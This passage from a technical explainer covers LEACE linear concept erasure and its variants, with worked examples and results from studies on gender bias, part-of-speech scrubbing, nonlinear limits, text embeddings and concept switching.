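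An edit along $d$ always moves the score in the right direction, but $\beta^\top d$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so "worst-case optimal" in the post's title does not imply a guaranteed minimum effect. A researcher who knew $\beta$ would do better to steer along $\beta$ itself. The argument also depends on the model reading the concept linearly. This is a stronger assumption than the weak one about the labels, since the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

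### Oracle LEACE and Free Form LEACE

LEACE is the smallest edit among affine functions of the input. The other two posts examine how much smaller the edit can be when it doesn't have to be affine.

Oracle LEACE may use the correct label of each input as well as the input itself. It predicts the vectors from the labels by linear regression, subtracts the prediction, and adds back the overall mean. EleutherAI shows that for two classes this amounts to a shift along the difference in means:

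$$x' = x + \big(\Pr(z = 1) - z\big)\,d$$

When the classes are equally common, every member of class 0 moves by half of $d$ and every member of class 1 moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the two means meet at their midpoint.

Free Form LEACE doesn't see the label, but it may apply any function to the input, however nonlinear. The formula that EleutherAI derives uses the probability of the label given the input, $f(x) = \Pr(z = 1 \mid x)$. For two classes it is

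$$r(x) = x - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}\,\big(f(x) - \Pr(z = 1)\big)$$

This resembles the Oracle edit with the best available guess at the label in place of the label itself.

An example with one-dimensional vectors shows how the three differ. Class 0 takes the values 0 and 2, class 1 takes the values 0 and 6, and all four combinations are equally likely. The class means are 1 and 3, and the overall mean is 2.

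| Method | What the edit may depend on | Class 0 {0, 2} becomes | Class 1 {0, 6} becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | the input, through an affine function | {2, 2} | {2, 2} | 6 |
| Free Form LEACE | the input, through any function | {0, 4} | {0, 4} | 2 |
| Oracle LEACE | the input and its label | {1, 3} | {−1, 5} | 1 |

The data has only one dimension, which LEACE has to delete, so it sends every value to the overall mean. Free Form LEACE can treat each value differently. An input of 0 is equally likely to come from either class, so $f(0) = 1/2$ and the value doesn't change. An input of 2 always comes from class 0 and an input of 6 always comes from class 1, and the formula moves both to 4. Oracle LEACE adds 1 to each value in class 0 and subtracts 1 from each value in class 1.

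Free Form LEACE requires estimating $f$, which is hard when the vectors have thousands of entries. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network for this if there is enough data, but the post applies the method only to a toy problem in which $f$ has an exact formula. Errors in the estimate can undo the guarantee. Suppose a network estimates the probability of class 1 as 10% for an input of 2 and 90% for an input of 6, when the true values are 0% and 100%. The formula then sends 2 to 4.5 and 6 to 3.5, the class means become 2.25 and 1.75, and a linear classifier can again learn something about the class.

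### How an eraser can backfire

Oracle LEACE makes the smallest change in the table, but it makes the class easier to identify. In the original data, an input of 0 could belong to either class, so the best possible classifier would be right only 75% of the time. After the Oracle edit, every member of class 0 is at a distance of 1 from the value 2 and every member of class 1 is at a distance of 3, so any classifier that can measure this distance is always right. The two means are equal, as the theorem requires, and a linear predictor gains nothing from the edited values, but the information about the class has doubled from half a bit to one bit. The extra half bit came from the label, which Oracle LEACE used to decide which way to move each point.

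EleutherAI therefore opens its post by warning against training deep networks on data edited with Oracle LEACE. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on such data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data, which EleutherAI calls backfiring. EleutherAI suspects that the method is most useful for editing the hidden states of a model that has finished training, because it can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

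LEACE can't add information about the concept in this way, because it applies the same function to every vector without looking at the label. Anything a classifier could predict from $r(x)$, it could also predict from $x$ by applying $r$ first. This is called the data processing inequality, and it also applies to Free Form LEACE once $f$ is fixed.

A related method backfired in later experiments. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the equal-means theorem to predictors that can use squares and products of a vector's entries. To guard against these predictors, the classes must have equal covariances as well as equal means. The Oracle output in the example doesn't meet this condition, because its variance is 1 for class 0 and 9 for class 1. Their eraser, QLEACE, equalizes both, but like Oracle LEACE it applies a different transformation to each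 class. They used it to erase the class labels from small photographs and then trained image classifiers on the result. Two modern designs, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their errors dropped sharply, and they ended with a lower loss than the same networks reached on unedited images. Pixel values all lie within a fixed range, so the possible images form a mathematical box. QLEACE skews this box differently for each class, and a likely cause of the result is that a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognize the shapes.

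Ordinary LEACE slowed learning for every network and dataset that Quirke and Belrose tested. The data processing inequality doesn't guarantee this, because it limits how much information is present but not how easily a network can learn to use it. They also tried an eraser that applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the class variances differ most. This eraser doesn't use the label of the image it edits, so it cannot add information, but in most cases the networks learned more easily from its output than from images edited with LEACE alone.

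## LEACE in use: gender bias, parts of speech and later tests

### Gender in professional biographies

Belrose and colleagues first tried LEACE on a fairness problem. They used BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts masked words, to encode a public collection of short biographies, each labeled with the person's profession and a binary gender. For each biography, they took the one last-layer vector that classifiers conventionally use as a summary of the whole text and erased gender from it.

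A logistic regression trained on the edited vectors predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE came close with a small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

Belrose and colleagues then tested for gender bias in a classifier that predicts a person's profession from the vector. They compared its true positive rates for women and men in each profession. For nurses, this rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and the classifier is biased if the rate is higher for women than for men. The researchers combined the gaps for all the professions into a root mean square and checked how closely each profession's gap followed its share of women.

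| Condition | Profession accuracy | Gap between genders | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not reported |

The paper describes both of the lower rows as results for a classifier fitted to the edited vectors, but the word "re-fitting" suggests that the classifier in the middle row was trained on the original ones. Refitting undid about two-thirds of the improvement. Anyone building a new system on edited vectors would normally train it on those vectors, so the realistic benefit is closer to the drop from 0.198 to 0.158, or about a fifth.

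### Why a gap survives

LEACE guarantees that any linear score has the same average for women and men across the whole dataset. The true positive gap compares women and men within a single profession, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Suppose that everyone in the data is a nurse or a surgeon, and that 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. A linear "nurse" score gives nurses 10 points more than surgeons of the same gender. If female surgeons average 0 and female nurses 10, the average for all women is 8. For men to average 8 as well, male surgeons must average 6 and male nurses 16. The overall averages are then equal only because men score 6 points higher than women in the same profession.

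*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is general. If the task label and the erased concept are correlated, and the concept's classes have equal means overall, no linear score can both separate the task classes on average and treat the concept's classes equally within each task class.

In this example the bias reverses, and the score now favors male nurses. In the biographies, however, the correlation of 0.392 means that the remaining gaps still tended to favor women in professions with many women, so overcorrection can't be the main cause. Differences within professions can also cancel out in the overall average, and equal average scores do not ensure equal true positive rates, which depend on how often the correct profession gets the highest score.

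*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes one response, TC-LEACE, which equalizes the means within each task class instead of overall. The paper tests it on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the private attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A standard audit could miss this, because an attacker who saw only the edited vectors did worse overall than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also made linear classifiers worse at predicting the diagnosis, and TC-LEACE recovered most of that loss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE's leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so its demonstrated benefit was more useful vectors rather than better privacy.

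SPLINCE, the variant that preserves the vectors' covariance with the task label, keeps the overall guarantee instead. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced it as SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They also proved that LEACE, SPLINCE and a plain orthogonal projection all lead to the same predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights). All three methods delete the same directions, and the new weights can compensate for any other difference. The size of the edit matters when training includes a penalty, or when the later parts of the model stay fixed.

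Holstege and colleagues tested the fixed case on Llama models, using prompts about professions. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, but keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, each extra point on a stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE in both models, but preserving a covariance exactly did not keep the model's behaviour unchanged.

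Nobody appears to have reported using LEACE to remove bias in a deployed system.

### Parts of speech, one layer at a time

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to test whether a model relies on a concept. They repeated Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing experiment on BERT, erasing information about 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time.

LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. INLP ran for 20 rounds and removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11 of 12. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP deleted almost half the dimensions.

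But a mild effect at an early layer doesn't show that the concept was useless there, because later layers may rebuild it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found a case of this after using LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the model's hidden states. After one attention sub-layer, which brings in information from other positions, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as before the erasure. LEACE had deleted the direction that encoded the measure, but not the information from which the model could compute it again. In BERT, an edit at layer 11 leaves the model little opportunity to rebuild the concept, which may partly explain why that edit did the most harm.

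### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer to prevent the model from rebuilding the concept, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They consider this impossible with INLP because the unintended damage it does at each layer would reduce the output to gibberish.

Concept scrubbing has to fit LEACE to the layers in order, because an edit at the first layer changes the hidden states that reach the second. An eraser fitted to the second layer of the unedited model would correct for means that no longer apply. The method therefore fits LEACE to the first set of hidden states, edits them, runs the edited states through the next layer, and repeats the process through the last layer. Storing the hidden states along the way took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them avoids this, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

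The experiment used LLaMA and Pythia models, with about 4 million tokens each for fitting and evaluation. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. For comparison, the researchers also erased random directions and ran an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). For a given set of hidden states, the version of SAL they used deletes the same directions as LEACE and gives the same linear guarantee. However, it uses an orthogonal projection, which ignores correlations between features. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

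| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
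| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Deleting a few random directions does almost no harm, so the number of deleted dimensions can't account for the damage. But this control is lenient, because most random directions carry little information that the model uses, while the part-of-speech directions also correlate with which word is present and what is likely to follow. Deleting other informative directions would be a stricter test.

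The size of the loss also probably reflects more than the model's reliance on parts of speech. SAL increased LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.51 bits more than LEACE did while erasing the same concept to the same standard, so the extra 1.51 bits must have another source. Belrose and colleagues point out that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the concept's importance. LEACE could also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one, since even the smallest possible edit may do collateral damage.

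The Pythia results make this likely. A predictor that used only token frequencies, with no context, would score 2.66, and three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE. Missing information alone can't explain a score above 2.66. The later layers, which weren't retrained, must have turned the unfamiliar vectors into confident but wrong predictions. The remedy for growing vectors may have contributed, because it blends LEACE with an orthogonal projection like SAL's. The LLaMA models stayed well below their frequency baseline, so they are better evidence that parts of speech matter. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

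*LIBERTy* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that explain a model's decisions through concepts. It uses LEACE to estimate how much a symptom affects a predicted diagnosis, by comparing the model's predictions before and after erasure. It calls erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation, because these concepts have no "absent" state to compare with. LEACE's guarantee doesn't depend on such a state, as it treats the classes symmetrically. But the objection does apply to causal claims, because the change in a prediction after erasing gender is not the effect of changing a woman into a man.

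### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

The most important limit, which Belrose and colleagues stated themselves, is that LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. This can be a problem even in a pipeline of linear classifiers. A profession classifier turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which is nonlinear, so a second classifier that reads those probabilities may recover gender. Belrose and colleagues also suggested building concept scrubbing into training, but warned that the network might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, which would make the scrubbing ineffective.

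*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested LEACE on a set of 300-dimensional vectors. A classifier identified a two-class concept with 88.0% accuracy before erasure and 84.5% after LEACE, where chance is 50%. FaRM, a nonlinear eraser, brought this down to 53.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%, whereas LEACE left it at 75.7%. LEACE still reduced the disparity between the two groups in the main classifier's predictions from 0.26 to 0.17, although FaRM reduced it to 0.06. A linear eraser can therefore make a classifier somewhat fairer while hiding very little from a determined attacker. Language-model agents asked to invent new erasers have also produced some that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes, with edits just as small.

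Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out what is possible when the distribution is known. If $X$ is the original vector and $A$ the concept, an eraser that leaves no information about $A$ can keep at most $H(X \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the vector once the concept is known. Four equally likely vectors, two from each class, carry two bits of information. The eraser must remove the bit that identifies the class but can keep the other.

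When the two classes' distributions have the same shape, the paper's method reaches this limit by mapping both classes onto the same set of outputs. LEACE happened to do this in the four-point example, where each point of one class landed on a point of the other. On the paper's synthetic data, LEACE kept most of the original information but left the concept detectable, while FaRM and a similar nonlinear method hid the concept but lost much of the other information. With real vectors, the paper's method has to estimate the distributions from samples, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate is. These results are consistent with the conjecture.

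LEACE can also remove too much, because it deletes every direction that covaries with the concept, however weakly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the concept is an embedding with as many independent directions as the vector being edited. Every direction of the vector covaries with some part of the concept, so exact LEACE returns zero for every input. This can't happen with a two-class concept, because there is only one direction to delete.

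### Embeddings, subspaces and switching

LEACE has worked well on text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and clustering tools use to compare documents. These vectors tend to cluster documents by source or language instead of by topic. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language from the output of ten embedding models. In one multilingual search test, the proportion of queries with the correct match as the top result rose from 18% to 83%. All ten models also grouped congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic better than before, and performance on a standard retrieval benchmark did not get worse.

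Linear erasure suits this task because search and clustering compare vectors by similarity or distance. If the vectors for German texts differ from those for French texts by a constant offset, a German text will look closer to other German texts regardless of subject. Equalizing the means removes the offset, and it hardly matters whether a neural network could still tell the two languages apart. Fan and colleagues add that erasure may distort information about a text's subject when subject correlates with source, and that it can't correct for influences nobody has labeled.

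Other researchers use LEACE to find a concept instead of removing it, since the directions it would delete also indicate where a model represents the concept. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) uses LEACE this way to locate the part of a speech model's vectors that tracks timing within a word. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) instead uses it to erase the distinction between political and non-political content from language models.

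*MidSteer* adapts LEACE to swap one concept for another instead of erasing it. Its LEACE-Switch formula subtracts twice what LEACE would, which reverses the covariance with the label instead of cancelling it. In the four-point example, LEACE-Switch moves every point by 2 instead of 1, so (0, 1) becomes (2, 1), (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the classes trade places exactly. The formula assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes and that the user wants to swap them in both directions. But someone who wants an image generator to replace dogs with cats usually wants it to leave cats as they are, and may want pictures of cars left unchanged too. The full MidSteer method drops both assumptions. In its developers' tests on language models and image generators, it switched concepts more reliably than ordinary steering or LEACE-Switch, with less effect on unrelated features.
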